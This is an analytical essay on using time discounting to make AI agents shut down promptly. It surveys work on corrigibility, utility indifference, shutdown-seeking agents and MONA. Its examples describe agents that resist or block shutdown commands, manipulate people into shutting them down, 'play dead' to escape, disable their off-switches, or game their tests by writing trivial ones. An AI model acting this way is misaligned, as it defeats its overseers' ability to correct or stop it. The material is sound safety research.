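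Prompt shutdown also depends on the floor being above zero. Suppose shutting down is worth 0 before step 1,000 and 1 from then on. The agent waits 1,000 steps however small γ is, because any positive number is more than 0. On the building site, this would happen if stopping early were certain to leave the site dangerous and a dangerous site had zero utility. The designer therefore has to give even a bad shutdown some positive utility.

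The designer can also speed up shutdown without changing γ by adding a constant to the payoff at every shutdown time. If the constant is 25, the building-site payoffs run from 25.5 up to 26. With γ = 0.99, shutting down at once is worth 25.5, and waiting one step is worth 0.99 × 25.75, or 25.49, so the agent that used to wait five steps now shuts down at once. Without shrinking, the bonus would not change the delay. With shrinking, each step of waiting takes 1% off the whole payoff, including the bonus, and that loss outweighs the improvement in the site. However, a bonus this large can also affect what the agent does before any command arrives.

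### Delays that depend on chance

The proof assumes that the agent knows how its payoff will develop. If the payoff depends on chance, the agent can run past the limit. Suppose shutting down is worth 0.5 until the site passes an inspection and 1 afterwards, and that the site has a 5% chance of passing at each step. With γ = 0.99, waiting for the inspection has an expected utility of about 0.83, so the agent waits. The site takes 20 steps to pass on average, but there is a 3% chance that it still hasn't passed after 68 steps, and the agent then has the same reason to keep waiting as it had at the start.

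A weaker guarantee still holds. With γ = 0.99, a payoff more than 138 steps away counts for less than a quarter of its value. If M is twice m, waiting can be worth at least m only if the agent has at least a one-in-three chance of shutting down within the next 138 steps. This is true every time the agent chooses to wait, so the chance that it runs forever is zero. But a designer can't use γ alone to guarantee shutdown within a fixed number of steps.

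### Gains that come in lumps

Comparing shutdown now with shutdown one step later gives the right answer for the building site, but not in every case. Suppose V is 0.5 until step 10 and 1 from then on, with γ = 0.95. Waiting one step reduces the payoff from 0.5 to 0.475, so the comparison favours shutting down immediately. But waiting ten steps gives a payoff of 0.95¹⁰ × 1, or about 0.599, so waiting is better. Immediate shutdown would be best only if the improvement came at step 14 or later.

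*Monotone Stopping Rule Problems*, a companion chapter to the one with the burglar, calls the one-step comparison the one-stage look-ahead rule and gives a simple example where it fails. Stopping pays 1 now, 0 at the next step, 2 at the step after that, and 0 from then on, so an agent following the rule takes the 1 and misses the 2. Provided that some best stopping rule exists, the one-step comparison can err only by stopping too early, when something better lies further ahead. If it favours waiting, waiting is right, because the agent has already found a plan that does at least as well as stopping.

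According to the chapter, the one-step rule is optimal if the agent must stop by some last step and if the rule, once it favours stopping, favours it at every later step whatever happens. The building-site payoff meets the second condition because its percentage growth falls at every step. Mathematicians call a positive function with falling percentage growth logconcave. *Logconcave reward functions and optimal stopping rules of threshold form* (Hsiau, Lin and Yao, 2014) covers payoffs that depend on the position of a random walk. If such a payoff is non-negative, increasing and logconcave, and the walk meets a further condition, it is best to stop as soon as the position passes a fixed threshold.

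Without a last step, the rule can fail even when the condition holds. In one of the chapter's counterexamples, the payoff for stopping is 1, then 1/2, then 1/3 and so on, while the payoff for never stopping is 2. Under the one-step rule, the agent would stop immediately, but the best plan is never to stop. This can't happen to an agent that gets 0 for never shutting down. In another counterexample, the loss from stopping doubles at each step, but each step also brings a one-in-two chance that the loss is cancelled. Waiting only one more step is always slightly worse than stopping, although an agent that keeps waiting will almost surely lose nothing. A lower bound on the payoffs rules out this case too.

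The lumpy case is the worrying one for a shutdown design, because a designer who compared each step only with the next would conclude that the agent shuts down at once. A simple agent that looks only one step ahead would do so, and might pass every test. A more capable planner with the same utility function and γ would foresee the improvement at step 10 and stay on for it. Both agents are still within the delay limit, which is 13 steps for γ = 0.95 and M/m = 2.

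### When the agent earns utility while it runs

An agent that earns r at every step, and receives a separate sum S at shutdown, behaves quite differently. Its utility for stopping at step t can be rearranged as

r/(1 − γ) + γᵗ × (S − r/(1 − γ)).

The first part, r/(1 − γ), is what the agent would earn by running forever, so only the second part depends on when the agent stops. If S is larger than r/(1 − γ), the bracket is positive and waiting shrinks the second part, so the agent should shut down at once. If S is smaller, the bracket is negative and the second part is a loss that shrinks with every delay, so never shutting down is best. If S equals r/(1 − γ), all stopping times have the same utility.

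With r = 1 and γ = 0.99, running forever is worth 100:

| shut down at step | utility with S = 101 | utility with S = 99 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 101 | 99 |
| 1 | 100.99 | 99.01 |
| 10 | 100.90 | 99.10 |
| 100 | 100.37 | 99.63 |
| never | 100 | 100 |

So a small difference in S determines whether the agent shuts down immediately or never, and no value of S makes it stop after, say, ten steps. Shrinking does allow a large enough S to make the agent shut down, because it keeps the utility of running forever finite. Without shrinking, that utility would be unlimited whenever r is positive, and no finite S would be enough. The S needed rises quickly with γ. When r is 1, S has to be at least 10 for γ = 0.9, 100 for γ = 0.99 and 1,000 for γ = 0.999.

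Economists study a similar choice in which someone can retire at any time for a lump sum. *Gittins Index, Pandora's Box, and Miller's Model of Learning and Labor Market* (2021) includes a theorem that retiring is always best if the lump sum is above one level, and continuing is always best if it is below a second, lower level. Between the two levels, the best choice can depend on the situation the person has reached. For an agent with constant earnings the two levels are the same, which is why the agent either stops at once or never stops.

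If earnings vary, the agent can stop partway. At any step, it gains by waiting one more step if it earns more in that step than (1 − γ) × S, the amount by which the shutdown payment shrinks. Take the agent that gets 100 for shutting down and earns 0.5 in the first step, 0.25 in the second, 0.125 in the third and so on. Without discounting, it always gained by waiting. With γ = 0.99, waiting a step loses 1, which is more than the agent earns in any step, so it shuts down at once. With γ = 0.999, waiting a step loses only 0.1, so the agent collects its first three earnings and shuts down at step 3.

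A designer who doesn't know the agent's earnings in advance can set S using an upper limit on them. If the agent can never earn more than R in a step, immediate shutdown is at least as good as any alternative when S = R/(1 − γ), and strictly better when S is larger. The designer needs to leave some margin above that threshold. With S = 101, the agent never shuts down if it finds work worth 1.02 per step instead of 1, or if someone sets γ to 0.9902 instead of 0.99.

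The preference for shutting down may also be weak. With S = 101, delaying for 68 steps lowers the agent's utility by less than 0.5 out of 101. A perfect maximiser wouldn't accept even that loss, but a real system only approximates the best plan, and an error of half a percent could easily be enough to make it delay. *Quantifying stability of non-power-seeking in artificial agents* addresses this by considering every near-optimal policy. If all policies within some margin ε of the optimum shut down within N steps on average, then in a sufficiently similar environment, all policies within ε/2 of the new optimum do so within N + 1 steps.

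This theorem holds only if the new environment has no state that closely resembles shutdown but lets the agent escape. In the paper's example of such a state, the agent "plays dead" for a long time, collecting a tiny reward, and eventually returns to activity. Nearly optimal agents in the new environment then never shut down, however small the change that introduced the state. The theorem also covers only sufficiently small changes, and according to the paper these may be too small to matter in practice.

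### Changing when the agent collects its earnings

The all-or-nothing result depends on the agent collecting its earnings as it goes. If it instead collects nothing until shutdown, it then receives its accumulated earnings plus S, all shrunk by γᵗ. This is the burglar's problem with a starting sum added. If r is positive, the agent should stop once its accumulated earnings plus S reach γr/(1 − γ). With r = 1 and γ = 0.99, this threshold is 99, so an agent with S = 0 works for 99 steps before shutting down, and one with S = 50 works for 49. An agent with S = 99 can shut down immediately without losing anything, whereas it would run forever if it collected its earnings as it went.

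The difference is that waiting now shrinks everything the agent has already earned. Dohmen and Trivedi's work shows that making past earnings decay isn't enough by itself to make an agent stop. They study agents whose rewards lose value after they are received. At every step, the agent's utility depends on the current value of everything it has earned, and a second discount factor applies to the future. Dohmen and Trivedi prove that, in environments with finitely many states and actions, this multiplies the value of every situation by the same constant compared with ordinary discounting. The best plans are therefore the same, so an agent that would run forever under ordinary discounting still does when its past earnings decay. To make it stop, the designer has to withhold the earnings until shutdown.

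Another possibility is to give the agent a reward of s for every step it spends shut down, instead of a single reward. Shutting down now is then worth s/(1 − γ), and running forever is worth r/(1 − γ). Both have the same denominator, so the agent shuts down at once if s is larger than r and never if it is smaller. Shrinking keeps the totals finite but doesn't affect whether the agent stops. With r = 1, for example, the agent shuts down at once if s is 1.01 and never if s is 0.99, whatever the discount factor γ is.

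### What zero stands for

So far, shutting down has had positive utility. If its utility is negative, shrinking it over time gives the agent a reason to delay. Suppose shutting down is worth −1 whenever the agent does it, and γ is 0.9. Shutting down now gives −1, doing it at the next step gives −0.9, and doing it ten steps later gives about −0.35. Never shutting down gives 0, the highest value. Without shrinking, the agent would have had no preference between shutting down now and later, so shrinking causes the delay it was meant to prevent. Dohmen and Trivedi describe the general tendency of agents who discount to want good outcomes sooner and bad ones later.

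This can happen by accident, because designers often score an outcome by what is wrong with it. Suppose they score the building site by its remaining risk rather than its safety, so that a shutdown at step t is worth −2^−(t+1) instead of 1 − 2^−(t+1). This only subtracts 1 from each shutdown payoff, so without shrinking the agent would rank the shutdown times as before. With γ = 0.9, however, shutting down is worth −0.5 at step 0, −0.225 at step 1 and −0.101 at step 2. The value keeps rising towards 0 without reaching it, so the agent never stops, whereas it would stop at step 2 if designers scored the site by its safety.

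Negative utilities can have the opposite effect on an agent that gets utility while it runs. If r is −1 and shutting down is worth 0, every further step lowers the agent's total utility, so it shuts down immediately. In both cases, the agent chooses the option worth 0 because every other option is negative. For an agent that gets utility only at shutdown, that option is never shutting down.

Martin, Everitt and Hutter (2016), in *Death and Suicide in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, prove a version of this for AIXI, an idealised agent that can learn any environment a computer could simulate but no computer could run exactly. They define death as the point when an agent stops receiving observations and can take no further actions. In their mathematics, the probabilities of the agent's next observation can add up to less than 1, and the missing probability is its chance of dying. They show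 that an agent maximising its expected rewards treats death exactly like a permanent state with a reward of 0, even if its model doesn't explicitly include such a state.

Their next two results concern an agent that already knows its environment. If its rewards are never negative and some action has positive value, it avoids any action that would certainly kill it. If its rewards are all negative and it can take an action that would certainly kill it, it does so immediately. Moving the rewards from a range of 0 to 1 down to a range of −1 to 0 therefore turns death from the worst outcome into the best. Subtracting a constant from all the rewards normally wouldn't change such an agent's behaviour, but here it does because the reward for death stays at 0. If the designers gave death an explicit reward and shifted that too, the agent's behaviour wouldn't change.

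These results correspond to the case where the agent gets s = 0 for each step it spends off. The proofs use only the sign of the rewards, so they hold at any discount rate. That counts against using shrinking utility as the main tool for this kind of agent. The agent shuts down at once without any discount if designers can make every step of running worse than being off, and adding a discount doesn't help if they can't.

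Martin and colleagues suggest using negative rewards as a tripwire. An agent that prefers termination would end itself as soon as it became competent enough to do so, before it could improve itself to a dangerous level. Designers wouldn't need to specify or enforce a danger threshold. But the researchers recognise that such an agent is itself a safety risk and that it is hard to design a relatively safe way for it to terminate.

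Shutdown is more complicated when the agent has to learn about its environment. Martin and colleagues prove that AIXI becomes more and more confident that it will survive, even if every step carries a real risk of death, because it only observes histories in which it survived. It can still believe that an action it hasn't tried, such as jumping off a cliff, would kill it. A learning agent could therefore keep a correct belief about a shutdown action it has never used. If it has used an unreliable one and found itself still running, it will trust that action less. This gives an agent that prefers being off less reason to try the action again, and an agent that prefers running less reason to avoid it.

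## How shrinking changes the agent's attitude to the command

A discount factor can make the agent obey a shutdown command sooner, but the agent may still try to stop people from giving the command or provoke them into giving it. Whether shrinking utility affects those incentives depends on what the designers shrink and when they start.

### Three ways to apply the discount

Take an agent for which carrying on without a command is worth 10. If the command comes, obeying is worth 6 and disobeying is worth 5, because people would get in its way. The designers choose γ = 0.9 and could apply it to the shutdown payoff alone, to everything from the command onward, or to everything from the moment the agent starts running. If the command arrives at step 10, the agent compares these utilities:

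| what shrinks | obey | disobey | no command | response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| only the shutdown payoff, from the start | 2.09 | 5 | 10 | disobeys |
| everything, from the command onward | 6 | 5 | 10 | obeys |
| everything, from the start | 2.09 | 1.74 | 3.49 | obeys |

If only the shutdown payoff shrinks, it falls from 6 to 5.4 at step 1 and 4.86 at step 2. Disobeying is still worth 5, so the agent ignores any command that arrives at step 2 or later. With γ = 0.99, it ignores commands from step 19 onward. If the discount started when the command arrived, the agent would shut down immediately if able. But if something delayed the shutdown for two steps, such as a crew still on the building site, the agent would then prefer to stay on.

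If all utility shrinks from the command onward, the agent obeys. But it expects 10 without the command and only 6 with it, so it would give up as much as 4 to stop a command that was otherwise certain to come. If the command had a one-in-four chance of coming, the agent would give up as much as 1 to stop it. If the shutdown payoff were raised to 12, the agent would instead give up as much as 2 to bring the command about. The command also starts the discounting, which can make the agent want it less. If a safe shutdown takes three steps, the payoff of 6 is worth only 4.4 when the command arrives, and the agent would give up as much as 5.6 to prevent it.

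If all utility shrinks from the start, the difference between 3.49 and 2.09 is only 1.4. But anything the agent gives up at step 10 has shrunk by the same factor, so it would still sacrifice up to 4 units of what it could earn at that step to block the command. With a shutdown payoff of 12, it would still sacrifice up to 2 to bring the command about. The discount does penalize manipulation that takes time. If blocking the command took a step, for instance, the agent's 10 might fall to 9, which is still more than 6.

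### How close the shutdown payoff has to be

Soares and colleagues prove that the agent will accept a loss in its ordinary work to make the shutdown command less likely if the shutdown payoff is too low, or more likely if the payoff is too high. In the second case, an agent that can't press its own button might do something harmful to make people press it. A payoff of exactly 10 would remove both incentives.

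Suppose the agent expects the shutdown command with probability 0.5. It can lower that probability to 0.1 or raise it to 0.9 by giving up 1 of the 10 units of utility it gets from ordinary work. With a shutdown payoff of 6, leaving the command alone has an expected utility of 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 6 = 8, while making it less likely yields 0.9 × 9 + 0.1 × 6 = 8.7, so the agent interferes. It leaves the command alone only if the shutdown payoff is between 7.75 and 10.25. If it had to give up only 0.1 to interfere, the payoff would have to be between 9.775 and 10.025. The less utility the agent has to give up to interfere, the more precisely the designers have to set the payoff.

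Shrinking everything from the start doesn't change this range, because it multiplies every utility in the comparison by the same number. If only the shutdown payoff shrinks, it moves down through the range. For example, if the payoff starts at 12 and interfering lowers the agent's utility by 1, the agent tries to bring the command about at steps 0 and 1, leaves it alone from step 2 to step 4, and tries to prevent it from step 5 onward.

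### Compensating the agent for the command

Stuart Armstrong, one of the authors of the 2015 model, proposed a method called utility indifference. It adds a compensating sum to the agent's utility when the command comes:

compensating sum = expected utility without the command − expected utility with it.

In the example, the sum is 10 − 6 = 4. The agent receives this sum whether or not it obeys, so obeying is now worth 10 and disobeying 9. It still obeys, and it no longer gains by preventing or causing the command. *'Indifference' methods for managing agent rewards* (Armstrong and O'Rourke, 2017) describes a family of such methods. Some make an agent's rewards depend on an event without giving the agent a motive to change the event's probability. Others make the agent act as if an event could never happen, or switch it from one reward function to another as if it hadn't anticipated the change.

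The designers can't calculate the sum just once. Soares and colleagues point out that if the agent wins the lottery, carrying on becomes more valuable, so the agent again has a reason to prevent shutdown. A loss would give it a reason to seek shutdown. In a model with many steps, the designers need a separate correction for every possible history of earlier steps.

Shrinking utility makes a fixed sum wrong even if nothing else changes. Suppose everything shrinks from the start except the sum of 4. At step 1, carrying on is worth 9 and obeying is worth 5.4 + 4 = 9.4, so the agent slightly prefers the command. At step 10, carrying on is worth 3.49 and obeying is worth 6.09. The correct sum would have been 3.6 at step 1 and 1.39 at step 10. Designers can fix this by shrinking the sum at the same rate, but they still have to recalculate it whenever the agent's prospects change.

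The timing of the sum also matters. If the agent receives all 10 only when it shuts down, and a safe shutdown takes three steps, the sum is worth 7.29 when the command arrives. The agent would then give up as much as 2.71 to prevent the command. To make it indifferent, the designers would have to add 7.72 instead of 4, so they would need to know in advance how long the shutdown will take. Giving the agent the sum as soon as the command arrives avoids discounting it, but the correct size still depends on the length of the shutdown.

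### What indifference fails to protect

Even a correctly calculated sum gives the agent no reason to keep itself easy to shut down. Soares and colleagues give the example of an agent writing software to control heavy machinery on a building site. One program obeys shutdown commands and gives the agent an expected utility of 10 if no command comes and 6 if one does. A second program ignores commands but is slightly quicker to write, so its expected utility is 10.01 if no command comes, but −1,000 if one does, because the result would be a disaster.

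The compensating sum is 4 for the first program and 1,010.01 for the second. After compensation, the first is worth 10 and the second 10.01, with or without a command, so the agent writes the second, which ignores commands. The same applies to successor agents. Shrinking everything multiplies both values by the same factor, so the choice doesn't change. Armstrong's own version avoids this failure, according to Soares and colleagues, but it still makes the agent act as if it had false beliefs and take bad gambles.

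Their other objection concerns an agent that gets 10 if a coin lands heads and 0 if it lands tails. If the agent only watches, its expected utility is 5. It could instead build an arm that presses the shutdown button whenever the coin lands tails. The button then stays unpressed only if the coin lands heads, so the expected utility given no press is 10. The compensating sum raises the utility of a press to 10 as well, so the agent builds the arm.

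Soares and colleagues call this managing the news. An agent with no access to its own shutdown button could commit to destructive behaviour whenever things go badly, so that people shut it down. They suggest this might be fixable if the agent considered what would have happened if the button had not been pressed, instead of conditioning on it not being pressed. They think the failure to preserve shutdown in new systems is harder to fix, because compensating the agent for losses at shutdown is central to the method.

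### Carey's errors in the reward function

In *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, Carey (2017) tests simple forms of compensation on an agent that learns what people value from the actions they recommend. A programming error reverses a sign in the agent's reward function in one case in ten. In half of those cases, the people lose 50 unless the agent shuts down. Without shutdown, these losses contribute −2.5 to the expected result, and the people can never gain more than 2. Carey hard-codes the agent to obey the shutdown command, but lets it avoid the state in which the command works.

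A large reward for shutdown makes the agent shut down even when its reward function is correct, so it does no useful work. Carey then tries a simple version of indifference, in which shutting down gives the agent the reward it would otherwise have expected from that point on. If avoiding the button slightly lowers the agent's expected reward, the agent doesn't avoid it, and the people can get a positive expected result. If avoiding the button slightly raises that reward, for example because the agent can reuse the button's hardware, a faulty agent avoids it, and the people have no strategy with a positive expected result. Shrinking utility would help if avoiding the button took an extra step, but would make the problem worse if it saved one.

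Keeping the agent exactly indifferent at every step means that its preferences often no longer determine what it does, because shutting down always ties with its best alternative. The designers could break ties by making the agent defer to people, but it would then have to defer whenever it could shut down, and there would be little point in giving it autonomy. Carey leaves this problem unsolved and notes that a badly chosen discount rate can lead to failures similar to those caused by the sign error.

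### Thornley's three theorems

Some of these difficulties also apply to some agents that don't maximise expected utility. Thornley's First Theorem concerns a situation in which the agent can leave the button alone, try to prevent a press or try to cause one. The agent will try to prevent a press if it prefers the outcome without one, and try to cause a press if it prefers the outcome with one.

The theorem has six conditions, including that the agent looks at least one step ahead, prefers a higher chance of an outcome it prefers, and cares about tampering with the button only for its effects. An agent that shrinks all its utility by a constant factor can meet all six, so this kind of shrinking doesn't avoid the theorem's conclusion.

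The agent might avoid both kinds of interference by having no preference about the button. According to the Second Theorem, this is rarely possible for an agent whose preferences are transitive and complete. Transitive means that if the agent prefers A to B and B to C, it prefers A to C. Complete means that for any two options, the agent either prefers one or values them exactly equally.

Thornley imagines an agent that discovers between 0 and 5 facts in either a short run or a long one, and prefers more facts to fewer in runs of the same length. If it is indifferent between 3 facts in a short run and 2 in a long one, it must prefer 4 facts in a short run to 2 in a long one. Each long run can therefore tie with (be neither better nor worse than) at most one short run. So at most 6 of the 36 pairs of a short run and a long run can tie, and the agent has a preference in at least 30. Shrinking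 utility over time might change which pairs tie, but it can't increase the maximum number of ties.

Exact indifference is fragile. If shutting down and carrying on are both worth 10, an opportunity that raises the value of carrying on to 10.01 is enough to make the agent resist shutdown. Armstrong's method avoids the theorem's conclusion by violating another condition, which requires that the agent's preference between two options not depend on what else is available. Suppose the agent's best job is worth 10, so the method raises the value of shutdown to 10. If a job worth 12 becomes available, the method raises the value of shutdown to 12, and the agent then prefers shutting down to the job worth 10. Thornley thinks this approach has some promise despite the objections from 2015, but is exploring incomplete preferences instead.

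The Third Theorem, which is about patience, is the most relevant to shrinking. Under it, an agent willing to give up some utility now for more later will, in some cases, also give up utility now to prevent or cause a later button press. Thornley's example is an agent that would rather discover 101 facts at the second step than 50 at the first. If being shut down is worth the same as discovering nothing, the agent will give up those 50 facts to prevent a shutdown at the second step.

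With γ = 0.9, the 101 later facts count for 90.9, so the agent would give up as many as 90 facts to get them. It would refuse to give up 50 only if γ were below about 0.495. Thornley lists impatience as one possible solution, but argues that less patient agents are generally less useful.

### Thorstad's reply

Thorstad accepts the First Theorem but disputes that it shows how hard it would be to shut down an agent about to cause a catastrophe. The theorem describes the agent's preferences when nobody has asked it to shut down. An agent that prefers to keep running in that situation may prefer to shut down once somebody asks. Similarly, a dog may prefer eating something disgusting to dropping it, yet drop it when its owner asks.

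Once Thorstad adds a request to shut down, an agent that cares about people's wishes is no longer indifferent to tampering with the button, because tampering would defy the request. The request is also evidence of danger, since people are more likely to ask for shutdown if they see danger. Suppose carrying on was worth 10 and shutting down is worth 6, but after the request the agent thinks there is a 10% chance of a catastrophe worth −100. Carrying on is now worth 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 100 = −1, so the agent prefers to shut down. It also has no reason to block such a request in advance, because blocking a warning doesn't remove the danger.

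This is a good reply to anyone who takes the theorem alone as proof that agents will resist shutdown. In the running example, by contrast, the command itself lowered the agent's utility. But the reply holds only if the agent sees the catastrophe as bad. Carey's faulty agent doesn't, because the sign error makes the harmful outcome look attractive. A shutdown command is needed most when something like this has gone wrong.

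Thorstad answers that imperfect agents needn't be so indifferent to people that they would cause a catastrophe after an emphatic warning, and that anyone who expects such indifference has to argue for it. Thornley had also doubted that designers could train a general and strong enough aversion to tampering. Thorstad responds that designers need to train this specific aversion only if agents are otherwise disposed to cause catastrophes and resist requests to stop. Neither paper establishes how likely agents are to have those dispositions.

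Shrinking utility can weaken the effect of a warning. If the catastrophe would come 50 steps later and γ is 0.9, its utility of −100 counts for only about −0.5 now. If the 10 comes from work the agent can do immediately, carrying on is still worth about 8.9 after the request, so the agent prefers it to shutting down, which is worth 6.

### Agents that want only to shut down

In Goldstein and Robinson's proposal for shutdown-seeking agents, the barrier to shutdown could be a locked safe with the off-button inside. The agent could open the safe only by cracking a code, but the designers would offer to open it once the agent had finished its tasks. An agent that can't crack the code does the tasks so that the designers will open the safe. If it learns to hack, it opens the safe and switches itself off, so the goal works as a tripwire, like Martin and colleagues' negative rewards. Goldstein and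 Robinson also argue that such an agent has less reason to gather resources or protect itself. Designers could train it by rewarding it for pressing the button, which Goldstein and Robinson consider much easier than getting the exact balance that indifference requires.

The agent might manipulate people into shutting it down. If asked for cute pictures of animals, for example, it might produce disturbing ones until someone turned it off. Goldstein and Robinson reply that this failure is relatively safe, because the agent ends up off and the designers can adjust the next version. They suggest punishing misbehaviour with a slow shutdown, which leaves the agent on but with too little computing power to manipulate anyone. Developers could also use shutdown-seeking agents only to test their development process, and then give deployed systems other goals. This would avoid the manipulation in deployed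 systems, but those systems would lack the tripwire.

Shrinking utility gives an agent that values being shut down more reason to manipulate people. Suppose its tasks take 20 steps and reliably lead to shutdown, while manipulating people into shutting it down takes 5 steps and might fail, leaving it on for good. Without shrinking, it would choose the tasks. If utility is multiplied by γ = 0.9 at each step, a shutdown worth 1 counts for 0.12 after 20 steps and 0.59 after 5, so the agent would try manipulation even with a 21% chance of success.

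But shrinking also makes a slow shutdown deter manipulation. An agent that doesn't care when it shuts down loses nothing by waiting longer. If γ is 0.9 and manipulation leads to a shutdown that takes 30 further steps, that shutdown counts for only 0.025, and the agent does better by completing its tasks.

Conitzer proposes making harmless exits easier for the agent than manipulating people. The agent would run inside a deliberately weak enclosure, itself inside a much stronger one, with an off-switch between the two. It could open the weak enclosure by solving puzzles that designers had included about what people are thinking. If the puzzles were easier than manipulating a person, an agent capable of manipulation would leave that way first. Conitzer acknowledges that designers might misjudge which is easier, or keep strengthening the weak enclosure to get more work out of the agent.

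An agent might also pursue shutdown less directly than this assumes. Conitzer suggests that a system trained to complete every objective it receives might postpone shutdown until it had finished its secondary task, even if told to shut down quickly.

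## Shorter planning horizons and their effects

The discount factor that makes an agent shut down promptly also applies to its ordinary work. An agent that won't wait five minutes for a better shutdown also won't wait that long for an equal improvement in its task results. Shortening the delay it will accept before shutdown therefore also shortens its planning horizon, which is how far ahead an outcome can be and still affect what the agent does now.

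### Prompt shutdown against long projects

Suppose the designers want the agent to delay shutdown by at most T steps, whatever it could gain by waiting, and know only that its payoffs lie between m and M, with m above zero. Rearranging the formula for the longest possible delay shows that the highest γ they can use is about (m/M)^(1/T). At that γ, an outcome nT steps away counts for γ^(nT), or (m/M)ⁿ, of its value.

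The length of a step drops out of that fraction, so only the range of payoffs and the tolerated delay matter. With a tolerance of one minute, distant outcomes keep these fractions of their value:

| M/m | after 10 minutes | after an hour | after a day |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10⁻¹⁰ | 10⁻⁶⁰ | 10⁻¹⁴⁴⁰ |
| 2 | 0.001 | 9 × 10⁻¹⁹ | below 10⁻⁴³³ |
| 1.1 | 0.39 | 0.0033 | 2.5 × 10⁻⁶⁰ |
| 1.01 | 0.91 | 0.55 | 6 × 10⁻⁷ |

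If the best payoff is ten times the worst and the tolerance is one minute, a result an hour away keeps only 10⁻⁶⁰ of its value, so the agent in effect ignores it. In standard double-precision arithmetic, the result would have no effect at all, because adding 10⁻⁶⁰ to a number near 1 leaves the number unchanged. Even with a tolerance of an hour and the same payoff ratio, a result a day away keeps only 10⁻²⁴ of its value.

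Designers can get the seemingly much better result in the last row of the table by adding a large constant to every payoff, so that the worst is worth 100 and the best 101. An outcome an hour away then keeps more than half its value, but the agent gains little from doing its task well, because excellent work is worth only 1% more than the worst acceptable work. An agent that only approximates the best plan could easily miss a difference that small.

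The narrower range also doesn't make the agent more willing to wait for a better result. In every row of the table, the designers chose γ so that one minute of delay cancels the whole difference between the worst payoff and the best. If the agent can collect 100 now, it won't work for two minutes to get 101, because the delay would reduce the value of that payoff to 99.

If the discount started only when the shutdown command arrived, the agent could plan long projects until then, but it would also have more reason to prevent the command.

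### Hurried work

Suppose an agent with γ = 0.9 per minute receives its utility when it finishes a task. It can fix a software fault with a rough patch in two minutes, for a utility of 5, or with a proper repair in ten minutes, for a utility of 10. The discounted utility is 4.05 for the patch and 3.49 for the repair, so the agent writes the patch.

The agent also takes risks to save time. Suppose a delivery robot with the same γ can take a slow road that always delivers the parcel in ten minutes, or a fast road that takes two minutes but may lose the parcel. If a delivery is worth 10 on either road and a lost parcel is worth 0, the robot takes the fast road as long as the chance of losing the parcel is below 57%.

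The same problem affects safety checks. Most people would consider an inspection well worth a minute if it raised the chance of success from 92% to 100%, but the agent would skip it because the improvement is too small to make up for a one-step delay.

### Damage that appears later

Impatience is most dangerous when the harm comes after the reward. In one example from informal discussions, an agent builds a skyscraper that soon collapses because of a fault people couldn't detect when it was finished. The agent receives its utility for the building immediately and discounts the collapse.

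Even a fairly patient agent would accept a disaster a month away to finish a little sooner. With γ = 0.999 per minute, a disaster worth −1,000,000 counts for about −240,000 if it happens a day later, about −42 if it happens a week later, and less than a trillionth of a unit if it happens a month later.

Designers can correct for some of this by having someone estimate the later consequences and including the estimate in the immediate payoff. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025) propose a method of training AI systems this way, called MONA (Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval). At each step, training uses only the immediate reward, which is equivalent to setting γ = 0. Part of that reward is an overseer's judgement of how useful the action will be later.

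MONA is meant to prevent multi-step reward hacking, in which an agent takes several steps to get a high reward in a way its designers wouldn't want. In one experiment, a language model wrote tests for a programming task and then wrote code to pass them. The reward for the tests depended on whether they were correct, but not on how thoroughly they covered the task. The model learned to write trivially easy tests under ordinary reinforcement learning, but not under MONA, because it gained nothing at the first step by making the second easier. The model trained with MONA got a lower measured reward, but its code did much better on high-quality tests that the researchers had held back.

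MONA shows that an agent trained with a very short horizon can still do useful multi-step work if an overseer considers the long-term effects of its actions. The overseer has to judge each action without seeing its actual results, because Farquhar and colleagues found that multi-step reward hacking could return when approval depended on outcomes. The method therefore depends on how well the overseer can predict those results. An overseer who can't see a flaw in an action will approve it, and the agent has an incentive to make its actions look better to the overseer than they are.

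MONA may also reduce performance, because the agent won't learn a strategy that its overseer can't understand, whether that strategy is harmful or excellent. Thorstad calls this kind of loss, accepted in exchange for safety, a "safety tax". Farquhar and colleagues study the method for future systems that could be far more capable than people. They don't recommend it for the systems of early 2025, whose potential for harm they considered limited.

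### How much an impatient agent can lose

How much a discounting agent loses depends on what its designers want. They may care about next year as much as about today, and use a low discount factor γ only to make the agent shut down. *Performance of Bounded-Rational Agents With the Ability to Self-Modify* (Tětek, Sklenka and Gavenčiak, 2020) gives the largest possible loss when an agent plans perfectly but uses a γ lower than the correct discount factor, γ*. The agent receives a reward between 0 and 1 at each step, so its total reward, discounted at γ*, is at most 1/(1 − γ*).

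The worst case is a choice between early and late rewards. Let k be the agent's half-life, the number of steps after which a payoff counts for half. One option pays 1 at each of the first k steps and nothing afterwards. The other pays nothing for k steps and then 1 at every step forever. By the agent's own discount factor the two are worth the same, so a slight change can make it take the early rewards. When γ is close to 1, the loss by the correct standard is about

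(2γ*ᵏ − 1)/(1 − γ*).

If γ = 0.9, a payment loses half its value about every seven steps. Suppose the agent must choose between a payment of 1 at each of the first seven steps and the same payment at every step after that. It values the early payments at 5.2 and the later ones at 4.8, so it takes the early ones. With γ* = 0.99, the early payments are worth 6.8 and the later ones 93.2. Across all such decisions, an agent with γ = 0.9 can lose at most about 87 out of a possible 100, as measured with γ*. A much smaller error is still serious, since an agent with γ = 0.98 can lose about 42.

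These are worst cases, and an agent whose tasks all finish within a few steps would lose far less. But long projects often have the structure that produces the largest loss, in which a period of work yields no benefit until it ends and the benefit then lasts.

### What a short horizon prevents

The same indifference to the distant future can make an agent safer. An agent that plans far ahead may have a strong reason to guard against even a tiny risk of someone switching it off. Suppose it doesn't discount future utility, expects to gain 1 unit per minute for a billion minutes, and believes there is a one-in-100,000 chance that people will switch it off at the start. Removing that risk is worth 10,000 units to it, so it would give up a day's work, worth 1,440 units, to remove it.

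A robot that folds laundry might care only about the next ten minutes. If seizing control of the world takes at least a day, the robot has no motive to begin, because none of the benefit would arrive in time. But it could still have a motive to stop people from switching it off during those ten minutes. If it can do that in two minutes, perhaps by locking the door or disabling its off-switch, it has eight minutes left for folding instead of ten. The precaution is worthwhile if the robot thinks there is more than a 20% chance that people will otherwise switch it off at the start.

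The laundry robot's horizon ends abruptly, whereas a discount factor reduces the value of later outcomes gradually, but the results are similar. If the value of folding halves every ten minutes, a day's delay multiplies it by about 10⁻⁴³. If utility has a ceiling, no later reward can make up for that loss. Spending two minutes securing itself lowers the robot's total utility by only 13%, so the robot would spend that time if it thought the chance of an early shutdown was higher than 13%. A short horizon therefore deters slow takeovers much better than quick interference with the shutdown command, and prompt shutdown depends on deterring that interference.

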